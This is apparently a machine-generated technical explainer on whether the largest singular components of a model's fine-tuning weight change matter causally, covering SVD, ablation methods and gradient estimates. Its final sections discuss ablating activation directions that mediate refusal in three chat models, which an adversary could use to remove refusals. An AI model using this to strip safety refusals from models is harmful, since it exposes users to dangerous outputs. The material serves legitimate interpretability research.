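# Are the top singular directions of a model's weight change causally important? Singular-value order against ablation effects

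## Weight changes, singular values and ablation

To fine-tune a model, developers take a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data, the base model, and train it further on a narrower set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. This changes the numbers in the network's weight matrices. To find out what the network learned, researchers often subtract the old numbers from the new, split the difference into simple pieces with the singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, and look first at the largest pieces. The new behaviour sometimes depends on these pieces, but a large piece can also have no measurable effect. Size alone does not show which is the case, so researchers have to remove the pieces and measure the behaviour again.

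### The change as a sum of components

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The weight change is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base model's matrix:

ΔW = W_ft − W_base

A large language model contains hundreds of such matrices, so its weight change is a long list of matrices, and each "top direction" belongs to one matrix in one layer.

The singular value decomposition rewrites ΔW as a sum:

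ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each term is a singular component. It takes the dot product of the input with the unit vector vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that multiple of the unit vector uᵢ to the output. The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular directions. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's.

*Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) explains the decomposition geometrically, starting with a 2×2 matrix that maps the unit circle onto an ellipse. The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, the u's point along those axes, and the v's are the input directions that the matrix maps onto them. The input directions don't determine the output directions. In Agron's worked example, the first input direction is at 34.1 degrees and the first output direction is at 10.9 degrees. If two singular values are equal,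 such as σ₃ = σ₄, any rotation of their two directions within the plane they span is equally valid. "The third direction" is therefore well defined only when σ₃ is clearly separated from its neighbours.

For example, the weight change with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) has singular values σ₁ = √8 ≈ 2.83 and σ₂ = √2 ≈ 1.41. The first component has input direction v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and output direction u₁ = (1, 0), which gives the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). The second has input direction v₂ = (−1, 1)/√2 and output direction u₂ = (0, 1), which gives rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). The two components sum to the original matrix.

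A component's variance share is σᵢ² divided by the sum of the squared singular values, which gives 8/10 and 2/10 here. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix (4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10), so a variance share is one component's fraction of the matrix's squared size. The variance order of the directions is their ranking by singular value, largest first.

A related number, the stable rank, condenses the whole list of singular values. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) defines it as a ratio of two squared norms, which comes to

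stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

For the example, the stable rank is 10/8 = 1.25. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank (the number of non-zero singular values), and it changes smoothly when the entries change a little, whereas the ordinary rank can jump. But because it is the reciprocal of the first component's variance share, it doesn't show how the rest of the variance is spread. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1. Its stable rank is 2, yet it takes 91 components to reach 95% of the squared size. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) uses the term "effective rank" for this second kind of measure, the number of components needed to reach a given share of the squared size. A claim that an update is "low-rank" could be based on either measure, so readers should check which one was used.

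### What the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees

Top-k truncation keeps the k largest components of ΔW and drops the rest. The case for it rests on a theorem from psychometrics. In *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, Eckart and Young (1936) started from factor theory's postulate that a matrix of much lower rank can closely reproduce a table of N people's scores on n tests. They asked which matrix of rank r is closest to a given matrix, as measured by the sum of squared differences with every entry weighted equally. They proved that setting the smallest singular values to zero until r are left gives the closest matrix. This matrix is unique unless the last value kept equals the first value dropped.

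*Low-Rank Approximation by Randomly Pivoted LU* (2026) states the modern, more general version. The same truncation is optimal in every unitarily invariant norm, which means every measure of a matrix's size that stays the same when one rotates the input or output space. Two cases matter most:

- In the Frobenius norm (the square root of the summed squared entries), the error is (σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …)^½.
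- In the spectral norm (the largest singular value), the error is σₖ₊₁.

In the spectral case, the outputs of the full update and the truncated update differ by at most σₖ₊₁ for any input of length 1.

The theorem's guarantee extends only to the output of one matrix. It does not account for the inputs the model actually receives, the later layers, or the score on any task. In the small example, top-1 truncation leaves rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), and no other rank-1 matrix comes closer to the original. But the truncation removes everything fine-tuning did to the second output coordinate, and the behaviour of interest may depend on that coordinate.

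Eckart and Young closed by asking whether the components of a matrix of test scores are the independent factors behind people's performance. They called that interpretation hypothetical and argued that it would be appropriate if two different groups of people taking the same tests yielded the same test-side directions. The analogous check on a fine-tuned model would compare directions across separate training runs. That would show only that a direction is reproducible, and a reproducible direction can still have no effect on the model's behavior.

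Some weight changes have no long tail to truncate. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves W_base unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product, up to a fixed scale factor, is ΔW. For a 4096×4096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the resulting LoRA adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values. Finding its singular directions still requires decomposing the product, because the columns of the thin matrices are not themselves singular directions. A rank-16 LoRA adapter also differs from a full update truncated to rank 16 after training. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) compared the two approaches on a benchmark of toxic comments. Truncation made a classifier rely less on a misleading cue, but LoRA at ranks from 16 to 256 did not. They suggest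 that when the rank is fixed during training, nothing pushes the optimizer to put the cue in components that will later be dropped, an explanation they present as consistent with the data but not proven.

### Why people call σ² "variance"

The use of "variance" for singular values comes from principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the directions along which a dataset varies most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, start with a data matrix that has one row per observation and one column per measured variable, with each column's mean subtracted. The squared singular values of this matrix, divided by the number of observations minus one, equal the variances of the data along the successive principal directions. In their example of nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, the first direction accounts for 78.8% of the variance and the second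 for 16.7%. These correspond roughly to a tooth's overall size and an aspect of its shape. "Variance" has its literal meaning here because the measurements differ from tooth to tooth.

Each σᵢ² of a weight change ΔW is a squared size. It is commonly called "variance", a term borrowed from data analysis, but the rows of ΔW are not observations, its columns have not been centred, and nothing in it varies from sample to sample.

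The borrowing is easier to defend for a matrix of activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes from an input, because each column belongs to a different prompt. But Jolliffe and Cadima point out that without centring (subtracting the mean), the decomposition ranks directions by their second moments, in which a constant shift counts as much as variation. In three families of open-weight language models, Nakamura found that capturing 95% of the "variance" in the activation differences took 12 to 17 components on average without centring and 76 to 80 with it. Most of the apparent concentration came from a single shift common to all the prompts.

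### Three matrices that papers decompose

"Top singular direction" can refer to at least three different objects, and a result about one does not apply to another without further argument.

The first is ΔW itself. Decomposing it requires only the two sets of weights, with no data, and gives the directions that each matrix's change reads from and writes to. The decomposition doesn't show whether real inputs contain much of v₁ or whether later layers use u₁.

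An activation-difference matrix is computed from the models' activations on particular inputs. Nakamura ran a base model and its fine-tuned sibling on the same 200 harmful requests, recorded each model's residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to) at the last token of the prompt, and made each difference one column of a matrix. Its u's are directions in activation space, but its v's are weightings over the 200 prompts and do not describe anything that a layer reads. A large singular value means that the two models differ a lot on these prompts, which ΔW alone does not show. However, the difference accumulates the effects of every altered matrix in earlier layers, so it cannot be attributed to any single matrix.

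It also reflects any difference in how the researcher ran the two models. Developers normally wrap prompts to an instruction-tuned model in chat formatting that the base model wasn't trained on, and Nakamura found that this mismatch alone inflated the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. The best-known inert direction (one whose ablation has no detectable effect on the behaviour measured) is the second direction of this kind of matrix for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Deleting it left refusals intact.

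The full weight matrix, before or after fine-tuning, can also be decomposed. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, did this for two models at successive stages of fine-tuning. In the first attention layer of Llama-3.2-11B, the singular values changed by no more than about 0.005. The singular vectors rotated much further. In another first-layer matrix, the angles began at 25 to 30 degrees for the leading vectors and rose towards 90 in the tail. The preprint still contains drafting notes, so its figures deserve some caution. No singular value of a matrix can move by more than the largest singular value of the change added to it, so a small ΔW guarantees that the singular values stay nearly constant. Singular vectors can still rotate a long way under a tiny change if their singular values are close together. Most of the structure this decomposition describes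 was present before fine-tuning, so a top singular direction of the fine-tuned matrix W_ft may not come from ΔW at all.

Jin and colleagues also remark that people often interpret singular values as measures of how important the corresponding modes are. That interpretation needs experimental support for all three objects.

### Removing a direction

Ablation means removing something from a network and measuring the effect on a specified behaviour. Ranking directions by how much the behaviour changes when each is ablated gives their causal order. There are two quite different ways to remove a direction u.

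Component removal subtracts σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from the fine-tuned weights, which undoes one part of the fine-tuning and leaves the base model's contribution in place. Projection ablation replaces each activation vector h with h − u(u·h). To remove k directions at once, it uses (I − UₖUₖᵀ)h, where the columns of Uₖ are the directions. This removes everything along the ablated directions, including any part that came from the base model.

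Suppose that on some input the base model writes 5 units along uᵢ and the i-th component of ΔW adds 1 more. Removing the component leaves 5 units, while projection ablation removes all 6. If the behaviour collapses after projection ablation, the experiment shows that the behaviour depends on something along uᵢ, but not that fine-tuning supplied it. Component removal tests only whether the behaviour depends on what this part of the fine-tuning added. Because the component writes σᵢ(vᵢ·x) along uᵢ, removing it has no effect on an input with nothing along vᵢ, whereas projection ablation can still remove what the base model writes along uᵢ.

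Nakamura discusses an intermediate operation as a possible attack, in which an adversary who has both models replaces the fine-tuned activation along u with the base model's activation along u. In the example, this leaves 5, as component removal does. It is the closest counterpart to component removal in activation space, although it also reverses any changes along u from earlier layers. The ablations in Nakamura's refusal experiment are plain projections, which would leave 0 in the example.

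Removing a direction always means substituting some value for it, whether zero or another, and the measured effect can depend on the value chosen. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units of image classifiers and found that clamping a unit to its average activation damaged performance more than clamping it to zero.

The same work includes an early comparison of descriptive and causal rankings, for single units in activation space. Morcos and colleagues scored each unit by its class selectivity, which is how strongly it responds to one class of image over the others, and then measured how much the network's loss changed without that unit. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it was −0.428,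 so the more selective units there tended to matter less. Selectivity differs from a singular value, but it had seemed an equally natural sign of importance.

Researchers can ablate directions singly or cumulatively. A single ablation removes only direction i. A cumulative ablation removes the top k directions together, and its curve plots the model's behaviour as k increases. The change from k − 1 to k measures the effect of removing direction k when the earlier ones are already gone, which can differ considerably from the effect of removing it alone. The curve also depends on the order in which directions are removed, so Morcos and colleagues averaged theirs over ten random orderings.

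Any ablation might do harm just by disturbing the network, so these experiments need controls. Nakamura deletes a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers, to test whether deleting any subspace of that rank would break the behaviour. Sun and Troitskii, who work on ΔW, instead keep k of its components chosen at random, or the k smallest, and compare the results with top-k truncation to test whether the components' order matters.

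However, neither control matches the amount removed or kept. A random 3-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space contains on average 3/4096 of a vector's squared length, less than a tenth of a percent, whereas the leading directions of an activation-difference matrix may contain far more. Top-k truncation likewise retains more of ΔW than any other choice of k components, as Eckart and Young proved. So when the top k directions have a larger effect than a random k, part of the gap may come from how much the experimenter removed or kept rather than from which directions were chosen.

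### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if keeping it alone, on top of the base weights, preserves the behaviour. Component removal tests necessity and top-k truncation tests sufficiency, and either property can hold without the other. If two components can each produce a refusal unaided, each is sufficient but not necessary, so removing only one of them will show no effect. If the behaviour needs both components, each is necessary but not sufficient, so removing either one destroys it.

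Keeping only the top k components of a weight change removes all the others, so one truncation can test both whether the top components are sufficient and whether the rest are necessary. When Sun and Troitskii truncated their classifiers' updates, accuracy held up while reliance on misleading cues fell. The top components and the base weights were therefore enough to maintain accuracy, but at least part of the reliance on the cues depended on the removed components. Because the same components can be sufficient for one behaviour and insufficient for another, a causal ranking of components always applies to one particular measurement.

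## Why a singular value does not fix a causal effect

Suppose a number B measures the behaviour of interest and changes smoothly with the weights. For example, B could be the log-odds that a model refuses, averaged over a set of harmful requests. Calculus then gives an estimate of how much removing one singular component of ΔW changes B. The estimate is a product, and the singular value is one of its factors. The other factors depend on the inputs and the rest of the network, which ΔW does not contain.

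### The effect of removing one component

Let G be the gradient of B with respect to one weight matrix, taken at the fine-tuned weights. It has the same shape as the matrix, and each entry is the rate at which B rises as that weight rises. Adding a small matrix E to the weights changes B by roughly the sum of the entrywise products of G and E. Component removal adds E = −σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, so

B(W_ft − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ) − B(W_ft) ≈ −σᵢ·uᵢᵀGvᵢ

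We call σᵢ·uᵢᵀGvᵢ the component's contribution to B. Removing the component lowers B if this contribution is positive, raises B if it is negative, and leaves B unchanged if it is zero, at least to this order of approximation.

*Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) proves that uᵢᵀGvᵢ is the derivative of a model's loss with respect to σᵢ, provided that no two singular values are equal. Computing it for every component of a matrix takes only one backward pass and one decomposition. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the derivative by σᵢ to predict how deleting the component will affect the loss. Both papers decompose whole weight matrices, but the algebra is the same for ΔW. *Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the derivative to LoRA adapters.

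The sign of the derivative is easy to misread. When B is a loss, a positive derivative with respect to σᵢ means that shrinking σᵢ lowers the loss, so deleting the component should help. Abbasi and colleagues read it this way. Sreeram and colleagues instead advise pruning where the derivative is strongly negative, which doesn't follow from their own lemma. This may be a mistake, but it need not invalidate their results, because they choose the final edit by measured accuracy.

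### Size, input and readout

The structure of G separates the remaining factors. At each token position t the layer receives an input x_t, and backpropagation supplies a vector δ_t, the gradient of B with respect to the layer's output at that position. G is the sum of the outer products δ_t x_tᵀ, and therefore

σᵢ·uᵢᵀGvᵢ = σᵢ · Σ_t (uᵢ·δ_t)(vᵢ·x_t)

The factor vᵢ·x_t measures how strongly the input excites the component. The factor uᵢ·δ_t, the readout, measures how fast B would rise if the layer wrote a little more along uᵢ, given what the later layers do with its output. Only the product of the two factors has a meaningful sign, because flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the component unchanged, as *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) points out.

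How much component i changes the layer's output depends on the input as well as on σᵢ. Over many tokens, the mean square of vᵢ·x is vᵢᵀCvᵢ, where C is the second-moment matrix of the inputs (the average of xxᵀ). The component's contribution to the output therefore has a mean squared length of σᵢ²·vᵢᵀCvᵢ. C is computed from uncentred inputs because the component multiplies the whole input, including any part that never varies. If C were a multiple of the identity matrix, the inputs would have the same mean square along every direction, and the singular values would rank the components by how much they change the layer's output.

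When C is not of that form, the decomposition can still account for it. Abbasi and colleagues multiply the matrix on the right by a factor S with SSᵀ = C, a step called whitening, and decompose the product. They prove that the squared error in the layer's output after truncation equals the sum of the squared singular values dropped from the whitened matrix. The whitened singular values therefore rank components by output change on the inputs used to estimate C.

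Abbasi and colleagues compare compression methods by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). With 20% of the weights of Vicuna-7B pruned, plain singular value truncation raised perplexity from 6.78 to 18,644, while SVD-LLM, which whitens the inputs, reached 8.41. Whitening has to come before truncation because rescaling afterwards can't restore a direction that truncation has removed. *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal* (2026) makes the same point about a different matrix, one that pairs activations with error signals. On Qwen2.5-3B, whitening that matrix on both sides before truncating gained between 2.7 and 17.2 points over the unscaled decomposition.

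The readout is easiest to study at a language model's last matrix, the unembedding, which turns the final hidden state into a score (a logit) for every possible next token. Only the softmax follows, converting the logits to probabilities. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) altered the final hidden state of ten open-weight models along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much as the random changes.

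A singular value does not determine a causal effect because it weights all tokens in the vocabulary equally, while the prediction depends on the few plausible ones. In Xu's example, a sentence about pouring milk stops just before naming the container, so "cup" and "glass" are both plausible. Adding one unit to both logits does not change which word the model prefers, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can. Xu found that the smallest singular directions hold a large share of such differences.

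Truncation gave the same result. In all ten models, dropping the 5, 10 or 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than dropping a random subspace of equal size. When Xu ranked the same directions by their estimated effect on the prediction, dropping the lowest 10 or 20% raised the loss less than the random choice in every model. These results are for whole matrices, not weight changes, and the singular value is misleading only at the very bottom of the spectrum. Over most of the spectrum, the effect per unit of logit movement stayed within about a factor of two of random. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

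### A three-direction example

Consider a weight change with three components, a single input x, and a linear score B = r·y, where y is the layer's output and r is a fixed readout vector.

| Component | σᵢ | Variance share | Input overlap vᵢ·x | Readout overlap uᵢ·r | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 71% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 26% | −0.5 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3% | 1 | 0.9 | +1.8 |

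Removing component 1, the largest, does not change B. Removing component 2 raises B by 1.2, and removing component 3 lowers it by 1.8. The behaviour therefore depends on component 3, even though that component has only 3% of the squared size. Ranked by causal effect, the components are ordered 3, 2, 1, the reverse of their order by variance.

Whitening would not help here, because it makes component 1 look even more dominant. Component 1 writes 20 units along u₁, while the other two write 3 and 2 units along their own directions, so it accounts for 97% of the squared length of everything ΔW adds to the output. Removing it has no effect because r is perpendicular to u₁, and r depends on the later layers, so it can't be determined from ΔW and the inputs. Because the contributions have opposite signs, a curve of cumulative removals need not fall steadily.

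### When the two orders agree

Component i has a larger effect than component j if

σᵢ·|uᵢᵀGvᵢ| > σⱼ·|uⱼᵀGvⱼ|

To first order, the singular-value order matches the order of ablation effects when σᵢ|uᵢᵀGvᵢ| > σⱼ|uⱼᵀGvⱼ| for every pair with σᵢ > σⱼ. This holds if the sensitivities |uᵢᵀGvᵢ| are equal and nonzero, or if they decrease along with the singular values. Otherwise, the gaps between singular values must be large enough to offset the differences in sensitivity. For example, a component whose singular value is five times the next one's has the larger effect only if the next component is less than five times as sensitive. If the larger component's sensitivity is zero, no gap is large enough.

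Suppose, as an idealised case, that fine-tuning were a single small gradient step that raised B itself, so that ΔW = ηG for some step size η. Then uᵢᵀGvᵢ = σᵢ/η, and each component contributes σᵢ²/η. Every contribution would be positive, and each component's share of the total effect would equal its variance share. This is probably the best theoretical reason to look at the top directions first, at least when the behaviour is what the training rewarded.

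Real fine-tuning differs from this simplified case in several ways. It takes many steps, and the gradient changes between them. Common optimisers rescale the gradient entry by entry, which alters its singular directions. Researchers also often measure something other than the training objective. For example, Sun and Troitskii's classifiers were trained to label comments correctly, and their reliance on a misleading cue was a side effect.

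Another way to get agreement is to weight the matrix by its readout as well as its input before decomposing it. *IO-SVD* (2026) describes a compression method that does this with one weighting matrix on each side. The method still scores each component by the magnitude of the first-order loss change, not by singular value alone, because two-sided weighting still describes average strengths. A component can get strong input and have a strong average readout while the products (uᵢ·δ_t)(vᵢ·x_t) cancel across tokens.

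### Where the linear estimate fails

The next term of the expansion adds the curvature of B:

B(W_ft − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ) − B(W_ft) ≈ −σᵢ·uᵢᵀGvᵢ + ½σᵢ²·hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the second derivative of B as the weights move along uᵢvᵢᵀ. The second-order term grows with the square of σᵢ, so other things being equal, the linear estimate is least reliable for the components with the largest singular values.

The linear formula fails when the gradient vanishes. If B is the loss that fine-tuning minimised, and training has converged on the same data, then uᵢᵀGvᵢ is near zero for every component. The formula then predicts that ablating any component will have almost no effect, even if the model can't do without it. Only the curvature and higher-order terms can distinguish the components.

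Saturation causes a similar error. Suppose a model refuses a request with log-odds of 6, a probability of 0.998, and one component supplies 8 units of those log-odds. The linear estimate predicts that removing the component lowers the probability by 0.02, but removal actually takes the log-odds to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted drop only to 0.10. On the log-odds scale, the effect is 8 units and the linear estimate is exact in this example. The linear estimate is even worse for a yes-or-no count of refusals, because the count's derivative is zero almost everywhere.

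Normalisation layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before the next layer reads it, so a component with no direct readout can still matter by changing the stream's size before rescaling. In the three-direction example, suppose a later layer divides y by its length before taking the dot product with r, and suppose ΔW supplies all of y. Removing component 1 then raises B from 0.03 to 0.17, because y is much shorter without the 20 units along u₁. The linear estimate captures about a fifth of that rise. In a real model the base weights normally supply most of the vector, so the effect would be much smaller, but it does occur. Xu cites earlier work on "entropy neurons", which write into directions that barely move the logits and act through the scale of the final normalisation.

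Rough curvature estimates don't necessarily help. Abbasi and colleagues replaced their first-order score with one based on the diagonal Fisher information, which approximates second derivatives with little compute. Perplexity on LLaMA-7B got slightly worse, rising from 11.44 to 11.98 with 40% of the weights pruned and from 45.17 to 46.32 with 60% pruned. They suspect that the diagonal approximation loses too much by ignoring interactions between weights.

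The contribution exactly equals σᵢ times the average of uᵢᵀGvᵢ as the component shrinks from full size to zero. But computing that average takes several backward passes, while deleting the component and rerunning the model measures the contribution directly. The gradient is useful mainly for choosing which of thousands of components to delete and test.

### The order depends on how the weights are written

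Different weights can compute exactly the same function, and their singular values can rank the directions differently. For example, suppose ΔW = diag(3, 2), so its two singular directions hold 69% and 31% of its squared size, and its input comes from a normalisation layer that multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. In both the base and the fine-tuned model, we can divide column 1 of the weight matrix by 3 and multiply the first gain (and the first bias, if there is one) by 3. Any other matrix that takes the same vector as input also needs its first column divided by 3. Each model still gives the same output as before for every input, but ΔW is now diag(1, 2), and the direction that came second is first, with 80% of the squared size.

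Removing either component has the same effect as before. For the first coordinate, σ falls from 3 to 1 while the input triples, so their product stays the same. The singular directions stay fixed here because the matrix is diagonal. In general, rescaling a column also rotates the singular directions, so the new components may not match the old ones.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, use a related argument against judging how well a network has trained by scores computed from its weights alone. They take a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying the first matrix by a positive number b and dividing the second by b leaves the output unchanged, but can make any norm-based score of a layer as large or as small as one likes. This rescaling preserves the order of singular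 values within each matrix, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. It also leaves ratios such as the stable rank unchanged. For a weight change, it makes it arbitrary which layer has the larger update.

Their experiments test a score that the theorem does not cover, the exponent α of a power law fitted to the squared singular values. They trained 100 small networks on handwritten digits, to a mean accuracy of 96.8%, and then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights. For three of the hidden layers, the reset lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, though it often moved α far outside the range that supposedly marks a well-trained layer. Replacing any one layer's weights with new random ones cut accuracy to about chance, with a similar spread of α. The rank correlation between α and accuracy averaged −0.05. Accuracy correlated much more strongly, at −0.78, with a measure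 that uses data, which is how often a layer's units differed from the original layer's in whether they activated.

Those resets are weaker evidence than the exact rescaling because they preserve the function only approximately, and they concern whole weights rather than singular values. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested singular values more directly by training networks in which every singular value stayed fixed at 1 and only the directions could change. These networks reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 97.5% when everything could change and 37.2% when the directions were random and fixed and only the singular values could change. So a network can learn this task, which is an easy one, even when the singular values of its matrices don't rank the directions.

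Transformers also allow exact rewritings. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) lists one that multiplies an attention layer's query matrix by a number a and divides its key matrix by a, and does the same for the value and output matrices. For values and outputs, any invertible matrix acting within a head can replace the number, so the scaling can differ across directions. Reordering a layer's hidden units is another exact rewriting. The singular values of ΔW stay the same if both models are reordered in the same way, but reordering only one can make the two models' singular vectors look unrelated even though that model's function is unchanged. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, raise this objection to comparing those vectors by cosine similarity.

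Xu avoids some of this ambiguity by multiplying the normalisation gain into the unembedding before decomposing it. In the example above, this step gives diag(3, 2) for both versions of the weights. Input whitening has the same effect, because when an input coordinate is tripled, the resulting change in C exactly offsets the division of the column. Neither step removes the ambiguity from rescalings on the output side, such as those between the value and output matrices.

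### Near-equal singular values

Wedin's theorem (1972) bounds how far a perturbation E can rotate a matrix's singular directions. The sine of the leading direction's rotation angle is at most ‖E‖/δ, where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E and δ is the gap between the leading singular value of the perturbed matrix and the second singular value of the original. A large rotation is therefore possible only when δ is not much larger than ‖E‖, and even a small gap doesn't guarantee one.

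The top singular direction of diag(1.00, 0.99) is the first coordinate axis. Adding 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries changes the singular values only slightly, to 1.002 and 0.988, but rotates the singular directions by 22.5 degrees. Here δ is about 0.012, so the bound on the sine of that angle is 0.41, and the actual sine is 0.38.

Now suppose the behaviour depends only on the first input coordinate and the first output coordinate, with B equal to the top-left entry of the matrix. Before the perturbation, component 1 contributes 1.00 and component 2 contributes nothing. Afterwards they contribute about 0.86 and 0.14, although the model has barely changed. A different random seed or a few more training steps could easily produce a perturbation of this size, so a claim that the second direction is inert needs a clear gap between σ₂ and the singular values on either side of it.

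The plane that the two directions span is far more stable if a wide gap separates both singular values from the rest. Removing both components together lowers B by 1.00 both before and after the perturbation. When several singular values are close together, researchers can therefore ablate their components as one block.

### Comparing layers

Sorting the singular components of every layer into one list by singular value does not show which components have larger effects. A component with singular value 5 in one layer may have a smaller effect than one with singular value 2 in another, because the layers may receive input vectors of different lengths and different computations follow them. The rescaling by b can also reverse the order of the two singular values without changing either model's output.

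Abbasi and colleagues tested pooled rankings on LLaMA-7B, which had a perplexity of 5.68 before compression. They ranked components from all the matrices by whitened singular values, which already account for the inputs, and deleted components under a shared budget.

| Which component to delete next | Smallest σ first within each matrix? | Perplexity with 60% kept | Perplexity with 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
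| Smallest σ in the whole model | Yes | 32,750 | 803,599 |
| Smallest predicted loss change, up or down | No | 88.7 | 341.3 |
| Smallest predicted loss change, up or down | Yes | 12.0 | 51.8 |
| Largest predicted fall in loss | Yes | 369,350 | 182,452 |
| Whichever keeps the running total of predicted changes near zero | Yes | 11.4 | 45.2 |

Deleting directions in order of singular value across the whole model ruined it, while ordering them by the size of the predicted loss change kept it usable at the milder setting. Singular values were still informative within each matrix, where deleting in order of singular value cut perplexity from 88.7 to 12.0 with the same gradient score. Whitened singular values bound the damage to a layer's output, while the linear estimate ignores the size of that damage.

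The worst result with 60% kept came from using the sign of the formula to delete the components whose removal should have lowered the loss most. Each prediction applies to one small change made alone, and deleting thousands of components together is a much larger change. A fine-tuning update is usually much smaller than the weights it modifies, so the linear estimate should be more accurate for ΔW, but confirming a predicted effect still requires an ablation.

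## Refusal in three model families, ranked both ways

In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Nakamura ranked directions by singular value, ablated them by projection, and counted how often three open-weight chat models still refused harmful requests. The directions came from activation-difference matrices, not weight changes, so the results rank directions in the residual stream and do not show which components of ΔW, if any, have the same effects.

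### Models, prompts and controls

Nakamura compared Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their instruction-tuned versions (the "aligned" models). Each pair processed the 200 harmful requests, on subjects such as fraud, weapons and cybercrime, and 200 harmless factual questions. Nakamura decomposed each layer's matrix separately, so "u₂" below means one vector per layer.

The ablations used 100 other harmful requests, so each reply accounts for one percentage point of the refusal rate. In the main runs, Nakamura removed directions at a band of middle layers and let the model write 100 tokens, always taking the most probable next one. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of 15 phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The control runs removed a random subspace of the same rank.

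### The chat-template confound

The chat formatting that inflates the effective rank is a template of fixed markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. If the aligned model gets text with the template and the base model gets text without it, the difference in their activations reflects both alignment training and the extra tokens.

To separate them, Nakamura built four matrices:

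- The naive matrix subtracts the base model's activations on bare text from the aligned model's activations on templated text.
- The template-matched matrix gives both models the template.
- The within-aligned matrix compares the aligned model with itself, with and without the template.
- The difference-in-differences matrix starts from the template-matched matrix for harmful requests and subtracts from every column the average shift on harmless questions.

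The naive matrix equals the within-aligned matrix plus the difference between the two models on bare text, so it contains the whole effect of formatting. On Llama that effect is spread over many directions. Nakamura reports effective rank, here at 95% of the squared size, as a fraction of the 4,096 dimensions. Converted back to a number of components and averaged over layers, it comes to about 54 for the within-aligned matrix, 46 for the naive one and 12 for the template-matched one. (The preprint's closing advice describes the naive matrix as overstating concentration. A higher effective rank means less concentration, so the error goes the other way.)

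Giving both models the template isn't a neutral control either. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B wrote gibberish when its prompts contained chat markers, and suggests showing the base model a few examples in a matched format instead. Some of the template-matched difference may therefore come from the base model handling the template badly. Nakamura acknowledges that some asymmetry of this sort remains, and the difference-in-differences matrix removes whatever part of it is the same for harmful and harmless prompts. Switching the template on and off is an established way to separate the effects of weights from those of formatting. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses it to study how models refer to themselves, and cites two earlier papers that used it for other questions.

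### A shift shared with harmless prompts

Matching the template corrects the rank, but it doesn't make the top direction a refusal direction. For comparison, Nakamura used a direction from work that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. This direction is the aligned model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, so computing it doesn't require a base model. They found that chat models refused much less when they could not represent this direction, and that adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

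| Matrix | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.32 | 0.37 | not given |
| Template-matched | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The table gives the absolute value of the cosine between each matrix's u₁ and this refusal direction, averaged over layers. A cosine of 0.34 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees, and 0.77 to about 40 degrees.

The values are low because, without centring, the top direction is nearly the same as the average column. In the Llama layers that Nakamura ablated, u₁ alone holds at least 80% of the squared size. The average column includes what alignment training changed for prompts in general as well as what it changed for harmful ones. Subtracting the average shift on harmless questions removes the general part and turns the top direction sharply towards refusal.

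Part of that agreement is built in, though. Write A for the aligned model's average activation and B for the base model's, both with the template. The average column of the difference-in-differences matrix is

(A_harmful − B_harmful) − (A_harmless − B_harmless) = (A_harmful − A_harmless) − (B_harmful − B_harmless)

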